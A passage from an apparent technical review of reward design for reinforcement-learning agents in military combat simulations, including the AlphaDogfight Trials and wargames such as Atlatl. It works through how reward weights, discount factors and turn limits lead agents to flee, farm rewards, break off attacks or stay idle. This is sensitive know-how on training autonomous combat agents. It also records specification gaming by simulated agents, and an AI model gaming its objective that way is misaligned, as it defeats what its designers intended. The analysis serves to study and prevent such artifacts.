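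Yao and colleagues (2015) scored whole fights, giving 70 per cent of the weight to the outcome, 20 per cent to the share of time in which no radar or missile was tracking the aircraft, and 10 per cent to the share of missiles that hit. A draw counted as a third of a win. An aircraft that flees at once, stays untracked and never fires would score 0.7 ÷ 3 + 0.2, or about 0.43. If a typical win scored 0.85 and a typical loss 0.10, fleeing would be the better plan for any agent with less than a 44 per cent chance of winning. A commander may want that behaviour, but it results from the value of a draw, which is easy to set without much thought.

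In Leuenberger and Wiering's (2018) gun duel, the agent earned 5 points for each bullet that hit and lost 25 if it was destroyed. Five hits destroyed an aircraft, so one kill exactly offset one loss. The agent also earned up to 0.1 points a step for altitude, to teach it to stay in the air. At the maximum altitude, 250 steps earn as much as a kill, before discounting. A cap on the total altitude reward per fight would still teach the agent to stay in the air, without letting it earn as much from altitude as from a kill.

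### Lockheed Martin's agent

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020 to test whether AI agents could learn to dogfight in simulated F-16s armed only with guns. Lockheed Martin's entry finished second of eight. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes the entry's reward function almost term by term.

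The simulation had no bullets. An aircraft damaged its enemy whenever the enemy was inside a cone two degrees wide in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of *d* feet,

damage per second = (3000 − d) ÷ 2500

An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or it dropped below 1,000 feet, and the fight was a draw if neither had lost after 300 seconds. The simulation's own reward counted only damage dealt. An untrained agent would rarely hold its aim precisely enough to do damage, so Pope and colleagues added shaping terms to the reward, with advice from fighter pilots.

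They trained three separate policies, each able to fly a whole fight, and a fourth that switched between them. Two angles appear throughout their formulas. The track angle measures how far the aircraft's nose points away from the enemy. The adverse angle is 0 degrees when the aircraft is directly behind the enemy and 180 degrees when it is directly in front.

| Term | Effect | Used in |
|---|---|---|
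| Relative position | up to +1 for being behind the enemy and pointing at it, −1 for being in front of it | control zone |
| Closing speed | rewards approaching from behind, mainly from far away | control zone |
| Too close | penalises up to 2 points for following within about 800 feet | control zone |
| Track angle | penalises pointing away from the enemy | both shooters, selector |
| Own gun aligned | rewards having the enemy in the sights | all |
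| Enemy gun aligned | penalises being in the enemy's sights | all |
| Altitude | penalises up to 4 points for flying below about 1,300 feet | all |

The signs in the printed formulas are worth checking before reuse. The penalty for being in the enemy's sights has two minus signs that cancel, which makes it a reward, and the penalty for being too close grows with distance. The text makes clear what both penalties were meant to do.

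The altitude penalty begins about 300 feet above the height at which an aircraft loses, which gives the agent a warning it can learn from. The penalty for enemy aim also starts early, when the enemy's nose is within about two degrees of the agent, although the enemy must point within one degree to do damage.

#### Three flying styles

The *control zone* policy tries to settle behind the enemy, where the enemy can do nothing to shake it off. Its position term is

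(θ − 2) × S − θ + 1

Here θ is the track angle divided by 180, and S is a switch that is close to 0 behind the enemy and close to 1 in front of it. Behind the enemy, the term becomes 1 − θ, so the agent earns most by pointing straight at its target. In front of the enemy, the term is −1 wherever the agent points, so the agent loses a point at every step of a head-on approach.

The two *shooter* policies have no such term. Their track-angle penalty is −θ^(4/9), which doesn't depend on which way the enemy faces. Pope and colleagues report that these policies learned to attack from all sides, including head-on, as expected from the formulas. The 4/9 power increases the reward for correcting the last few degrees of aim. Reducing the error from ten degrees to one improves the reward by about 0.18 a step, compared with 0.05 if the penalty were proportional to the angle.

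The shooters differ in how their gun rewards vary with distance. The *conservative shooter* has a constant factor of 3 for its own aim and −3 for the enemy's. The *aggressive shooter* has a factor for its own aim that rises from 2 at 2,900 feet to 4 at 1,000 feet, and its penalty for enemy aim also grows as the range shrinks. The aggressive shooter learned to take the most damaging shots even when these exposed it to a counter-move. The conservative shooter preferred to hold a position from which it could keep scoring, even if it scored little. It also dodged distant fire as hard as close fire, which made it the more active evader.

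Training conditions reinforced these styles. Both shooters began every practice fight with one aircraft already in the other's sights. Such fights ended too quickly to teach much, so the team gave both aircraft ten times the normal health. The control zone policy started its practice fights from a much wider range of positions.

None of the three policies was best from every starting position. The aggressive shooter did better when it began nose to nose with the enemy, and the control zone policy did better from neutral starts.

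#### Rewarding the choice between policies

Ten times a second, the policy selector chose which of the three policies would fly the aircraft. Its reward consisted of a track-angle penalty, gun factors of 5 and −5, and the altitude penalty. The altitude penalty was included because switching between safe policies could still crash the aircraft into the ground.

Pope and colleagues tested 13 versions, each in 300 fights against an earlier version and the two shooters. Three of the versions show what the small track-angle term contributed. Draws are the fights that were neither won nor lost.

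| Version | Selector's reward | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9a | guns, track angle, altitude | 185 | 46 | 69 |
| 9b | the same, with one more day of training | 191 | 52 | 57 |
| 10 | guns only | 150 | 91 | 59 |

Version 10 lost no more often than the others, but it won about 40 fewer fights and drew about 40 more. A penalty for pointing away from the enemy apparently turned draws into wins by keeping the agent on the attack. The difference is too large to be luck in the test fights, but each version came from a single training run, and version 10 also used a control zone policy with an extra week of training.

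Lockheed entered version 9b because it had the largest margin of wins over losses, 134. The margin for 9a was 116, and a difference of 18 could easily arise by chance.

### Breaking off at 800 feet

In the final, Lockheed lost to Heron Systems, a small company, by 16 fights to 4. Most fights ended in the first nose-to-nose exchange of fire, which nearly destroyed Heron's aircraft as well. Pope and colleagues counted 7 per cent more shots by their own Lockheed agent than by Heron's, but it fired from farther away and did less damage per shot. Inside 800 feet, it seemed to stop attacking and manoeuvre for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept attacking.

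They suspect two causes. Practice with ten times the normal health taught the agent that a fight continues after the first exchange. It also had no information about the enemy's health, so it could let a nearly beaten opponent go.

A more direct cause may be the published reward formula, in which Pope and colleagues multiply the reward for the agent's own aim by a range factor that drops steeply below 1,000 feet. The next table applies their formulas to an agent with perfect aim. The last column shows the selector's penalty if the enemy is also aiming at the agent.

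| Distance (feet) | Damage per second | Conservative shooter | Aggressive shooter | Selector | Selector's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 5.0 | −5.0 |
| 1,500 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 | −5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | −5.0 |
| 800 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 | −5.0 |

At 2,500 feet, the selector earned its full gun reward for a shot that did little damage. At 800 feet, it earned almost nothing for a shot more than four times as damaging, while the penalty for being in the enemy's sights stayed at full strength. A mutual head-on attack was neutral at long range but lost the selector almost 5 points per decision at 800 feet, so the reward favoured breaking off.

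Pope and colleagues describe the selector's gun terms as resembling the simulation's damage formula, and expected this to keep its strategies in line with the contest's scoring. But the two differ at the distances that decided the final. If two aircraft close at a steady speed with perfect aim, the stretch from 800 to 500 feet accounts for only 12 per cent of the firing distance but 23 per cent of the damage, so an agent that gives up that stretch can easily lose by a small margin.

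The range factor may also be a misprint, since the same set of formulas contains others. No published test separates its effect from the two causes the team suggests. But the factor predicts both the long average range and the loss of interest near 800 feet, so a designer should check it first. Plotting the shaped reward and the real damage against distance on one chart would have shown the mismatch before training.

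The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which built the simulation and ran the contest, tried to avoid this kind of problem. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) warn that shaping often encourages unintended behaviour and limits the solutions an agent can find. They trained their own strongest opponents through self-play, with each agent fighting earlier copies of itself. They also used a curriculum that started with an easier task and moved a step closer to the real fight whenever the agent won often enough. They argue that a well-designed curriculum may make shaping unnecessary. The designer must then choose the practice tasks carefully, as Lockheed's experience with extra health shows.

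### Heron's head-on gun attacks

DeMay and colleagues attribute Heron's success to "aggressive and highly accurate forward gun attacks". After beating Lockheed, Heron's agent flew five fights against an Air Force F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the service's weapons instructor course. It won all five, mostly with quick kills at the merge, when the two aircraft meet head-on. Banger survived the early passes only in the last fight, by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane of the attack.

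APL's account does not include Heron's reward function, so it does not show whether a particular reward term taught the agent to attack this way. In Aviation Today (2020), Heron's Benjamin Bell attributed the agent's accuracy to the network controlling the aircraft smoothly and often enough to make "high aspect shots", meaning shots from well forward of the target. He also said that Heron relied on reinforcement learning alone.

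#### Did the scoring encourage them?

Several features of the contest favoured a head-on attack. Damage depended on aim and distance, and was greatest at the closest permitted range. A shot from the front did as much damage as one from behind. A winner with almost no health left got the same credit as an undamaged one. Pope and colleagues list gunfire and low altitude as the ways to lose, and do not mention collisions.

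In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, a serving squadron commander writes that the Navy bans head-on gun attacks in training because the two aircraft may collide. Pilots therefore seldom have the habit of shooting at the merge, where they would have about three seconds to aim while also avoiding the other aircraft. He writes that Heron's agent spent no effort on self-preservation. Banger, the human pilot, may have been at a disadvantage because he followed habits that keep pilots alive in a real cockpit.

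Other observers saw the same thing. The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) compared the contest to a game of chicken. GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute that entered one of the losing agents, noted that fighter pilots do not typically win by facing an opponent and shooting. According to *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight*, DARPA's programme manager thought the agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that its makers had not considered.

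The loss exchange rate measures the missing risk. Heron beat Lockheed by 16 to 4, losing one aircraft for every four it destroyed. That is an excellent result in a tournament, where a loss counts as much as a win and neither side may decline to fight. But a commander who valued one aircraft and its pilot at more than four enemy aircraft would have refused that exchange. The rate also depends on the opponent, because Lockheed's agent tended to break off early and two equally good head-on attackers would lose aircraft one for one.

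#### The case for the defence

The contest rules allowed frontal gun attacks, and the task was to beat opponents within those rules. All eight teams had the same simulation to train in. The squadron commander advises against dwelling on the artificial rules, because the aim at a real merge is also to shoot first. Training rules ban frontal gun attacks for safety, but an enemy need not follow them.

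The attacks also took skill. He counted 15 valid gun shots by Heron's agent over the five fights and none by the pilot. The other finalists had the same scoring and months of practice, so they should have matched these attacks if they were easy. Lockheed's agent also beat an Air Force weapons instructor pilot 5–0, partly with head-on shots, although its designers had penalised exposure to enemy fire. The two teams designed their agents' training separately, yet both agents used the tactic, which suggests that it came more from the contest's rules and gun model than from either team's reward shaping.

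On this evidence, the head-on attack was a sound way to fight under the contest's conditions, but its success is weak evidence about real combat, and not only because of the scoring. Both agents always knew the enemy's exact position, speed and attitude, which DeMay and colleagues list among the unrealistic features of the Trials. Sensor errors would badly impair a gun attack that depends on aiming within one degree during a pass of a few seconds. Bell himself pointed out that the format put the human at a disadvantage, according to Sandboxx's *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*.

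Pope and colleagues suggest that their own agent might make a better wingman where self-preservation matters most and nose-to-nose attacks are not feasible. Their agent lost the final, so they had an interest in making this argument, but it is reasonable because the tournament ranked agents by how often they won, and a squadron that also counted surviving aircraft might rank them differently.

### Opponents that should not simply win

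The aircraft in the Dutch study were meant for training pilots, but Toubman and colleagues acknowledge that all three rewards favour optimal behaviour over realistic behaviour. They chose optimal behaviour because it is easier to quantify.

Källström and Heintz (2019), of the Swedish aircraft maker Saab and Linköping University, ran exploratory experiments with a simulator for fighter-pilot training. Their paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Computer Generated Forces using Open-Source Software*, offers design advice but does not report win rates or a tested reward. They point out that an opponent's goals may have to change from one session to the next, for example to match a trainee's skill, and that an instructor should be able to state those goals in familiar terms without programming the behaviour.

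They list several things such an opponent might care about: which targets to attack, which assets to protect, how much fuel and ammunition to use, and how much risk to accept. A single reward fixes the balance between these before training. They therefore recommend keeping a separate reward for each objective, which also allows agents with adjustable priorities. An instructor who wants a more cautious enemy can then ask for one directly, whereas a designer with a single reward would have to guess a new penalty and train again.

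Källström and Heintz also found a practical difficulty with potential-based shaping. In air combat, distances are large and time steps short, and the shaping reward can then have the wrong sign. Suppose that the potential is minus the distance to the target in kilometres and the discount factor is 0.99. An aircraft 100 kilometres away that flies half a kilometre in the wrong direction receives

0.99 × (−100.5) − (−100) = +0.505

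Flying half a kilometre towards the target earns +1.495, so the right direction is still better and the guarantee holds. But an agent that has tried only the wrong direction receives a positive reward and may repeat it. A positive potential causes the opposite problem. If the potential is 100 and rises by one for each kilometre of progress, the aircraft must advance about 1.01 kilometres in one step to avoid a negative reward. At 300 metres a second that takes more than three seconds, so an agent that acts every second is penalised for flying straight at its target.

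A curriculum avoids this because it does not change the reward. Källström and Heintz suggest starting the agent close to its target and moving the start farther away in later lessons, or adding enemy air defences one at a time. An instructor could also save the agent after each lesson and use the saved versions as opponents of graded difficulty.

EpiSci, another of the eight AlphaDogfight teams, later tested a simulated training opponent against a pilot flying a real aircraft. According to the AI newsletter The Batch, the former Royal Air Force pilot faced a simulated Chinese J-20 fighter that EpiSci controlled with a mixture of learned behaviour and fixed rules. The company limited the agent to behaviour useful for training beginners, and its vice-president Chris Gentile said that "it wasn't kill-at-any-cost". The agent could still respond to the pilot's tactics and mistakes. Fixed rules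 restrain an opponent bluntly, but an instructor can read them more easily than a penalty in a reward function.

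## Setting the time horizon

Changing the discount factor can produce different tactics even when every reward stays the same. Boron showed this at the Naval Postgraduate School in 2020, in a thesis and in a conference paper with Christian Darken, *Developing Combat Behavior through Reinforcement Learning in Wargames and Simulations*. Atlatl's smaller battles are reconstructions of his scenarios.

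### Massing or splitting the force

Boron tested whether a neural network could learn two principles of war, mass (concentrating strength against one target) and economy of force (committing no more to each task than it needs). His Blue units attacked a static Red force on featureless ground, with two Blue units against one Red, two against two, and three against two.

In the last of these battles, one Red unit was weaker than the other. Cannon and Goericke report that with a discount factor above 0.98, all three Blue units attacked the stronger Red unit together and then moved on to the weaker one. Below 0.98, the Blue units ended the battle sooner by splitting up: two attacked the stronger unit while the third attacked the weaker one, and the two joined the third when they had finished.

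The difference between the two attacks came from a setting of the learning algorithm. An observer would probably credit the agent with a tactical judgement, because an instructor could find support in doctrine for either attack. Boron also compared three algorithms and found that Trust Region Policy Optimization might do better than the other two when combat was deterministic.

Cannon and Goericke could not check the threshold in Atlatl because two attackers there usually destroy a Red unit before a third can fire, so massing all three gains nothing. They tested only the split attack.

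### The break-even discount factor

*Training Intelligent Red Team Agents Via Reinforcement Deep Learning* (Ballard, 2022) builds on Boron's code and gives the code's deterministic combat rule. A company starts with a strength of 150, and at each step it inflicts damage equal to a tenth of its current strength. This rule is enough to compare the two attacks in an invented battle where three full-strength Blue companies face one full-strength Red company and one of strength 75, and all units in contact fire at the same time.

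| Plan | Steps of fighting | Extra steps of marching | Blue strength lost | Blue strength left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three attack the stronger unit, then the weaker | 4 + 2 | 4 | 44 | 406 |
| Two attack the stronger unit while one attacks the weaker | 6 | 0 | 71 | 379 |

Massing saves 27 points of strength because the stronger Red unit dies sooner and the weaker one, out of range, does no damage in the meantime. It takes four steps longer because the whole force has to march from one enemy to the next.

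Suppose that Blue receives one reward, equal to its remaining strength, when the last Red unit dies. The agent is indifferent between the plans when

406 × γ⁴ = 379, so γ = (379 ÷ 406)^(1/4) ≈ 0.983

The agent should mass if the discount factor is above 0.983 and split if it is below. The same formula works for any two plans with a single positive reward at the end. The break-even discount factor is the smaller reward divided by the larger, taken to the root given by the number of extra steps. It would be 0.966 with a march of two steps and 0.993 with a march of ten. The four-step result is close to Boron's 0.98 only by coincidence, since the reward and the weaker unit's strength are made up. But the change is in the same direction as his, and the discount factor alone can produce it.

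The threshold also depends on how long a step lasts. A discount factor of 0.98 per step halves the value of a reward for every 34 steps of delay. If the agent decides every ten seconds instead of every second, the equivalent discount factor is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. Leaving it at 0.98 lengthens the halving time from 34 to 340 seconds of simulated time, which may change the agent's tactics even with the same reward function.

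### Impatience that looks like a taste for casualties

With a discount factor of 0.95, a delay of four steps reduces a reward by almost a fifth. In the battle above, the agent would therefore choose a plan that finished four steps sooner over the slower plan, which lost 44 points of strength, as long as the faster plan lost less than about 120. To a commander watching the recording, the agent would appear to sacrifice most of a company to save a few moments, even though the reward counts each surviving soldier the same whatever the discount factor.

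Discounting can also encourage an agent to accept losses when the reward function penalises each loss as it happens. Suppose the designer cautiously sets the penalty for losing a platoon at 30 points, three times the 10-point reward for destroying an enemy. A platoon can destroy an enemy now, but doing so leaves it in a position where Red will destroy it 40 steps later. Without discounting, the attack loses 20 points overall. At a discount factor of 0.95, the later penalty shrinks to 3.9 points, so this reckless attack gains 6.1. The attack breaks even at a discount factor of about 0.973.

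Raising the discount factor above 0.973 is a better way to stop this trade than raising the penalty for losses. At a discount factor of 0.95, the penalty would have to rise from 30 to about 78. With a penalty that high for immediate losses, an agent may stop fighting altogether, as the Atlatl agents did under a heavy penalty. Raising the discount factor leaves the penalty for immediate losses unchanged.

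### Why designers choose a low discount factor

The usual reason for a low setting has nothing to do with tactics. If chance adds the same amount of independent noise to the reward at each step, the variance of the return in a long battle is proportional to

1 ÷ (1 − γ²)

If rewards vary independently and equally from step to step, the variance of the discounted return over a long battle is about 5 times that of a single step's reward at a discount factor of 0.9, and about 50 times at 0.99. The agent therefore needs roughly ten times as many battles to average out the luck at 0.99. A designer with limited computing time has a good reason to choose the lower discount factor, and may never find out which plans it rules out.

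Alt treated noisy and delayed feedback as the central difficulty for learning agents in defence simulations, but looked for the answer in the learning algorithm. His method, Direct-Q Computation, estimates what an action is worth from an exponentially weighted average of rewards. In its basic form, such an average moves a fixed fraction α of the way towards each new reward:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

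A small α smooths out random variation in the rewards but reacts slowly. If the rewards are independent, the variance of the average is about 5 per cent of that of a single reward when α is 0.1, and 43 per cent when α is 0.6, a value Alt used in several tests.

Alt first tried his method on a bandit problem, in which the agent chooses repeatedly among ten options with unknown rewards. After 250 choices, averaged over 500 repetitions, the standard algorithm SARSA did best when the rewards contained no noise, and Alt's method did best when they contained noise of variance 1. A bandit involves no delay, so this tests only half of the problem. He also used grids of 5 by 5 and 10 by 10 squares, with 500 trials repeated 1,000 times. He reported faster learning on the benchmarks and in the applied simulations.

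A reward designer can cope with luck by averaging over more battles or by lowering the discount factor. Lowering the discount factor takes less computing time but, unlike averaging, can change which plan is best.

Ballard's experiment shows how easily a study can miss this effect. It tested discount factors of 0.965 and 0.995, which lie on either side of Boron's threshold. Its 304 training runs also varied the map, the sizes of the forces and several learning settings. The discount factor made no significant difference to training time, changing it by a few seconds in an average of 577. But each run had a fixed number of policy updates, either 50 or 250, and training time measured how long the computer took to carry them out. An agent that massed and one that split could take equally long to train, so the finding gives no reason to treat the discount factor as harmless.

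### A discount factor chosen for military reasons

Sometimes the problem being modelled calls for haste. *Dynamic Operational Planning in Warfare* (2024), a game-theoretic model of military campaigns, uses the discount factor to represent both sides' incentive to finish before casualties mount or political will fades. Tracking losses explicitly would have made the model too large. A lower discount factor approximates their effect by making an objective worth less if it is taken late, when the army that takes it has been worn down.

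Using a discount to represent attrition isn't justified in a simulation that already counts losses, because the discount would count them twice. It can also increase losses by pushing the agent to finish sooner. In the three-company battle, the faster plan leads to higher losses.

The paper also mentions that 1 − γ can be interpreted as the probability that the conflict ends after each stage. This helps in checking whether a discount factor suits the scenario. A discount factor of 0.98 corresponds to a 2 per cent chance of ending at every step, so the conflict lasts 50 steps on average. If each step is ten seconds, that is about eight minutes, which may suit a gun duel but is too short for a brigade attack.

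The campaign model also assumes that both sides equally want the conflict to end. A defender who wins by holding out until relief arrives benefits from prolonging it, so using the same discount factor for both sides would make that defender fight badly.

### Charging for every step

A designer who wants a quick result can instead subtract a fixed number of points at each step. These penalties can add up until a late victory scores lower than an early defeat, whereas discounting, if all rewards are positive, can reduce the value of a late victory almost to zero but not below it.

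Suppose an agent receives 100 points for a win, −100 for a loss and −*c* for each step, with no discounting. It can fight on for 200 steps with a 40 per cent chance of winning, or charge the enemy and certainly lose after 20 steps.

- fight on: 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 − 200c = −20 − 200c
- lose quickly: −100 − 20c

Losing quickly returns more than fighting on when the per-step penalty *c* exceeds 80 ÷ 180, or about 0.44. With a penalty of 0.5, which is small next to the 100 points for a victory, fighting on returns −120 and a quick defeat returns −110.

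The threshold is much lower for an untrained agent. If the agent wins only 1 per cent of its long fights, losing quickly scores better as soon as the penalty exceeds 0.011 points per step. In the first hours of training, the agent may learn to get itself killed and then never fight long enough to discover that it could win. A penalty that is safe for a trained agent can therefore still prevent an untrained one from learning to fight.

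The distance penalty in the Army's OpSim version of TigerClaw carries the same risk, and continuing to penalise destroyed units until the battle's scheduled end removes it in both cases. Another solution is to reward speed only on success, and Alt's travel-time reward at the final waypoint in COMBATXXI came close to this. The sign of the reward still matters, because if the reward is minus the travel time, a unit that never arrives receives no penalty.

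### The last turn

Most combat simulations stop after a fixed number of turns, and anything that would have happened later does not count. Changing the number of turns can change tactics abruptly. In Cannon and Goericke's first city experiment, Blue could walk straight to the city and arrive on turn 11 of 20, or fight Red first for 100 points and arrive on turn 13 or 15. The next table is for shorter battles with everything else the same, assuming that the fight with Red is over by turn 10. As before, *v* is the city's value per turn.

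| Turn limit | Straight to the city | Fight first, average | City value above which skipping the fight is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10v | 100 + 7v | 33 |
| 13 | 3v | 100 + 0.5v | 40 |
| 12 | 2v | 100 | 50 |
| 11 | v | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | none |

If the city is worth 60 points a turn, the agents should still ignore Red in a 12-turn battle but fight in an 11-turn one. In a ten-turn battle, no point value would make the city worth visiting. Someone who shortens a scenario to save computing time may therefore get an agent that appears to have different priorities.

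A turn limit also lets some bad attacks raise the score near the end. A raid that earns 40 points on its first turn and loses 20 on each of the next four loses 40 points overall. If it is launched on the second-to-last turn, it gains 20 points overall because the episode ends after the first loss.

Whether an agent can learn such a last-minute raid depends on whether its input includes the turn number. Cannon and Goericke's network received the positions and strengths of the units, which unit was moving and, in some scenarios, the terrain, but not the turn number. It could not distinguish turn 5 from turn 19 when the positions were the same, so it had no direct way to delay a raid until the end. Omitting the turn number also adds what is effectively noise to training, because the same position has different values on different turns. A unit in the city on turn 11 has ten rewards to come,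 while on turn 19 it has two.

A turn limit may also partly explain why none of Alt's learning agents in UrbanSim recommended the order clear, hold, build. If the benefits of building take several turns to appear, a force that builds only in the last five of the 15 turns will not get full credit for them. Running the same strategies for 25 turns would test that explanation.

In 180 of Ballard's 304 runs, the trained Red force won none of its 100 test battles. Ballard interprets this as neither side eliminating the other, although Red could also have lost some of those battles. If most battles do run out of time, the points for a draw influence training more than the points for a victory.

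### Discounting in a capture-the-flag game

Martin and Jhala (2022), in *Dynamic Discounting in Decision-Making*, compared several ways of discounting in a civilian strategy game. Two teams of up to five workers tried to take a flag from the centre of a 9-by-9 map back to their base within 2,000 steps. The rewards combined small immediate payments with a large delayed one:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
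| Winning the game | +100 |
| Returning the flag | +100 |
| Losing, or running out of time | −100 |
| Attacking the enemy flag holder | +1 |
| Holding the flag | +0.1 |

Agents trained for 10 million steps with ordinary discounting, called geometric in the paper, and with two formulas taken from research on human choice. In the discounting formulas, *i* is the number of steps until the reward arrives.

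| Discounting | Weight on a reward *i* steps away | Flags grabbed per game | Steps holding the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γⁱ | 8.0 | 545 |
| Exponential | e^(−γi) | 3.3 | 251 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 ÷ (1 + γi)ˢ | 2.8 | 210 |

The geometric agents returned the flag much less often. They tended to grab it and then form a blockade around the worker holding it. Martin and Jhala call this impulsive, because the agents collected small rewards instead of the large one.

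With γ at 0.95, a reward ten steps away has a weight of 0.60 under geometric discounting, but less than 0.0001 under the exponential formula as printed. The supposedly impulsive agents, which used geometric discounting, were therefore far more patient than those using exponential discounting, unless the program used a different formula from the paper. Holding times also varied so much that the standard deviation exceeded the average in two of the three groups.

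The reward favours bringing the flag home over the blockade. Even if holding the flag earns 0.1 at every step, holding it forever gives a discounted return of only 10 at a discount factor of 0.99, whereas bringing it home earns 200 at once. An agent that could bring the flag home should therefore have done so. The blockade looks like a local optimum that the agents reached before they had learned to bring the flag home reliably.

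The penalty for running out of time should have made that local optimum unattractive, but because of discounting, it gave the agent almost no incentive to stop for most of the game. At a discount factor of 0.99, a loss of 100 points 2,000 steps away counts for less than a millionth of a point. On the same assumption about holding, the return from sitting on the flag until time runs out stays positive until about 240 steps before the limit.

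Martin and Jhala also tried raising the discount factor during training, a schedule that François-Lavet and colleagues had proposed in 2015 to speed up learning:

new γ = 1 − 0.98 × (1 − old γ)

The discount factor starts at 0.95 and is updated every 100,000 steps, passing 0.98 a little before halfway through training and ending near 0.993. In principle, the short horizon keeps noise low early in training, and the finished agent still has the preferences of a long horizon. In Boron's three-against-two battle, however, the agent would spend almost half its training learning to split the force and would then have to unlearn it. In the flag game, agents trained on this schedule held the flag for an average of 441 steps, the same as agents trained with a fixed discount factor.

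A third scheme tied the discount to how strongly the agent preferred its chosen action. These agents held the flag for only 123 steps and returned it most often, which was the object of the game, yet they had the lowest average reward. If holding the flag earned 0.1 per step, they earned about 32 fewer points per game from it than the others. Returning the flag was worth 300 points more than a time-out, so their lead in flags returned can't have been much more than ten percentage points, unless other rewards differed a good deal.

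## Telling tactics from artifacts of the reward

An agent that avoids fighting may be maximising a reward that is higher when it does not fight. It may also have stopped improving before it learned to fight well, or have learned that its scripted enemy never searches for it. These faults look alike in a recording but need different fixes. The checks below help tell them apart, and recomputing the reward comes first because it needs only arithmetic.

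| Check | Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the reward of the behaviour and its obvious rivals | the odd behaviour earns the most | wrong weights |
| | a rival earns more | local optimum |
| Compare the reward with a measure the agent was not trained on | the reward rises while the measure gets worse | wrong weights |
| Change one weight and retrain | behaviour flips near the calculated break-even point | wrong weights |
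| | behaviour stays the same well past that point | local optimum |
| Train several agents from different random starts | they settle on different behaviour | local optimum |
| Change the opponent | performance collapses | dependence on a scripted opponent |
| Watch replays | an unexpected trick appears | any of the three; recompute with the trick as a rival |

### Recomputing the reward

Basak and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory trained eight Blue marines to fight eight Red ones in StarCraft II, on a small map with two hills. Blue received 10 points for each enemy killed and another 200 for killing all eight, with no penalty for its own losses. A battle lasted at most 120 steps. Of ten agents that learned without guidance, three ended up doing nothing.

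A victory earned 280 points, a defeat with three kills earned 30, and standing still earned zero. No attack could earn less than standing still, so the reward weights cannot explain why the agents stayed idle. They were in a local optimum, and a designer could not have fixed this by reducing the penalty for losses, because there was none. The Atlatl agents that avoided combat under a double penalty for losses behaved in much the same way, but avoidance was their best policy.

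The reward was at least partly to blame when agents avoided combat in *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator for training teams of agents. A team receives the change in its own average health minus the change in the enemy's, then 1 point for a win or −1 for a loss. *TABX* reports that the −1 often made agents avoid combat. The simulator therefore uses average health to decide any battle that runs out of time, and counts a tie as a loss for the learning team.

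The effect of that rule is easy to work out. Suppose that the winner of a fight keeps a share *m* of its health, the loser keeps none, and the learning team wins with probability *p*. Without discounting, the expected return from fighting is

(2p − 1)(1 + m)

The *TABX* rule returns −1 for an unfought battle, so with *m* at 0.5 the team should fight whenever its chance of winning exceeds about 17 per cent. If an unfought battle returned zero, the threshold would be 50 per cent. A team also wins on health if it lands the first hit and then runs until time expires, so anyone who uses the rule should look for that behaviour in the replays.

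Recomputing can also reveal a term that does not do its job. Black and Darken (2024), in *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a later version of Atlatl with the reward

max(change in score, 0) × (Blue strength now ÷ Blue strength at the start) + 25 at the end of the game

The revised score improves on the earlier Atlatl design by subtracting one point, instead of two, for each point of Blue strength lost. Its multiplier also uses strength in every scenario, which avoids the reversed ranking that came from counting units.

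The 25 bonus points were meant to stop units from moving into enemy range on the last turn. As printed, the reward gives them to every agent when the game ends, wherever its units stand, so a reckless last move earns the same bonus as a safe one. Multiplying the bonus by the share of strength left would discourage reckless moves, but only weakly, because a force that had lost 50 of its 500 strength points would lose just 2.5 bonus points.

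### Measures outside the reward

A measure that is not part of the reward can still mislead as badly as the reward if it leaves out the mission. In the marine battles, the reward did not include own casualties, and the three idle agents scored best on that measure because they lost almost nobody. Basak and colleagues avoided relying on own casualties alone by also reporting win rates, enemy casualties and the length of battles.

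Averages over several agents can hide the same failure. The ten unguided agents averaged 55 steps per battle, but probably none of them fought battles of that length. The published average and spread fit seven agents that won in about 27 steps and three that stood still for all 120. The ten agents lost an average of 2.4 marines. If the idle agents lost none, the seven that fought lost about 3.4 each.

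Agents that behave differently can score alike, even on a sound outside measure. In *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, a Naval Postgraduate School dissertation, Black (2024) rated a dozen scripted and learning agents on Atlatl's game score over 10,000 battles each. One script pursued the nearest enemy, another held its position, and a third went for Red-held cities, while a learning agent was rewarded for preserving its strength. All four averaged between −50 and −54.

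### Changing a weight

The cleanest test is to change one number in the reward and predict the result in advance. In Atlatl's city experiment, the results matched the prediction, as most agents fought when the city was worth less than the calculated break-even value and none did when it was worth more. Few other studies varied a single weight, but Black came close by training agents with the same algorithm and network on the same 5-by-5 boards under different rewards. On the common game score, the agent with a balanced reward averaged 144, the one trained to take cities 28, and the one trained to kill −233. The agent trained to kill may have been very good at killing, and its low score shows that its reward and Atlatl's score rank behaviour differently.

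This test may also be worth applying to results that authors attribute to something else. Black and Darken compared their learning agent with a script on boards of increasing size, with more units on the larger ones.

| Board | Learning agent | Script | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 181 | 50 | −340 |
| 5 by 5 | 225 | 124 | −629 |
| 6 by 6 | 88 | 125 | −724 |
| 10 by 10 | −620 | 135 | −1,158 |

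Red used the same script in every battle. When Blue used that script too, Blue scored well above zero, so the set-up favours Blue, and the learning agent's score of 88 on the 6-by-6 board is less impressive than it looks.

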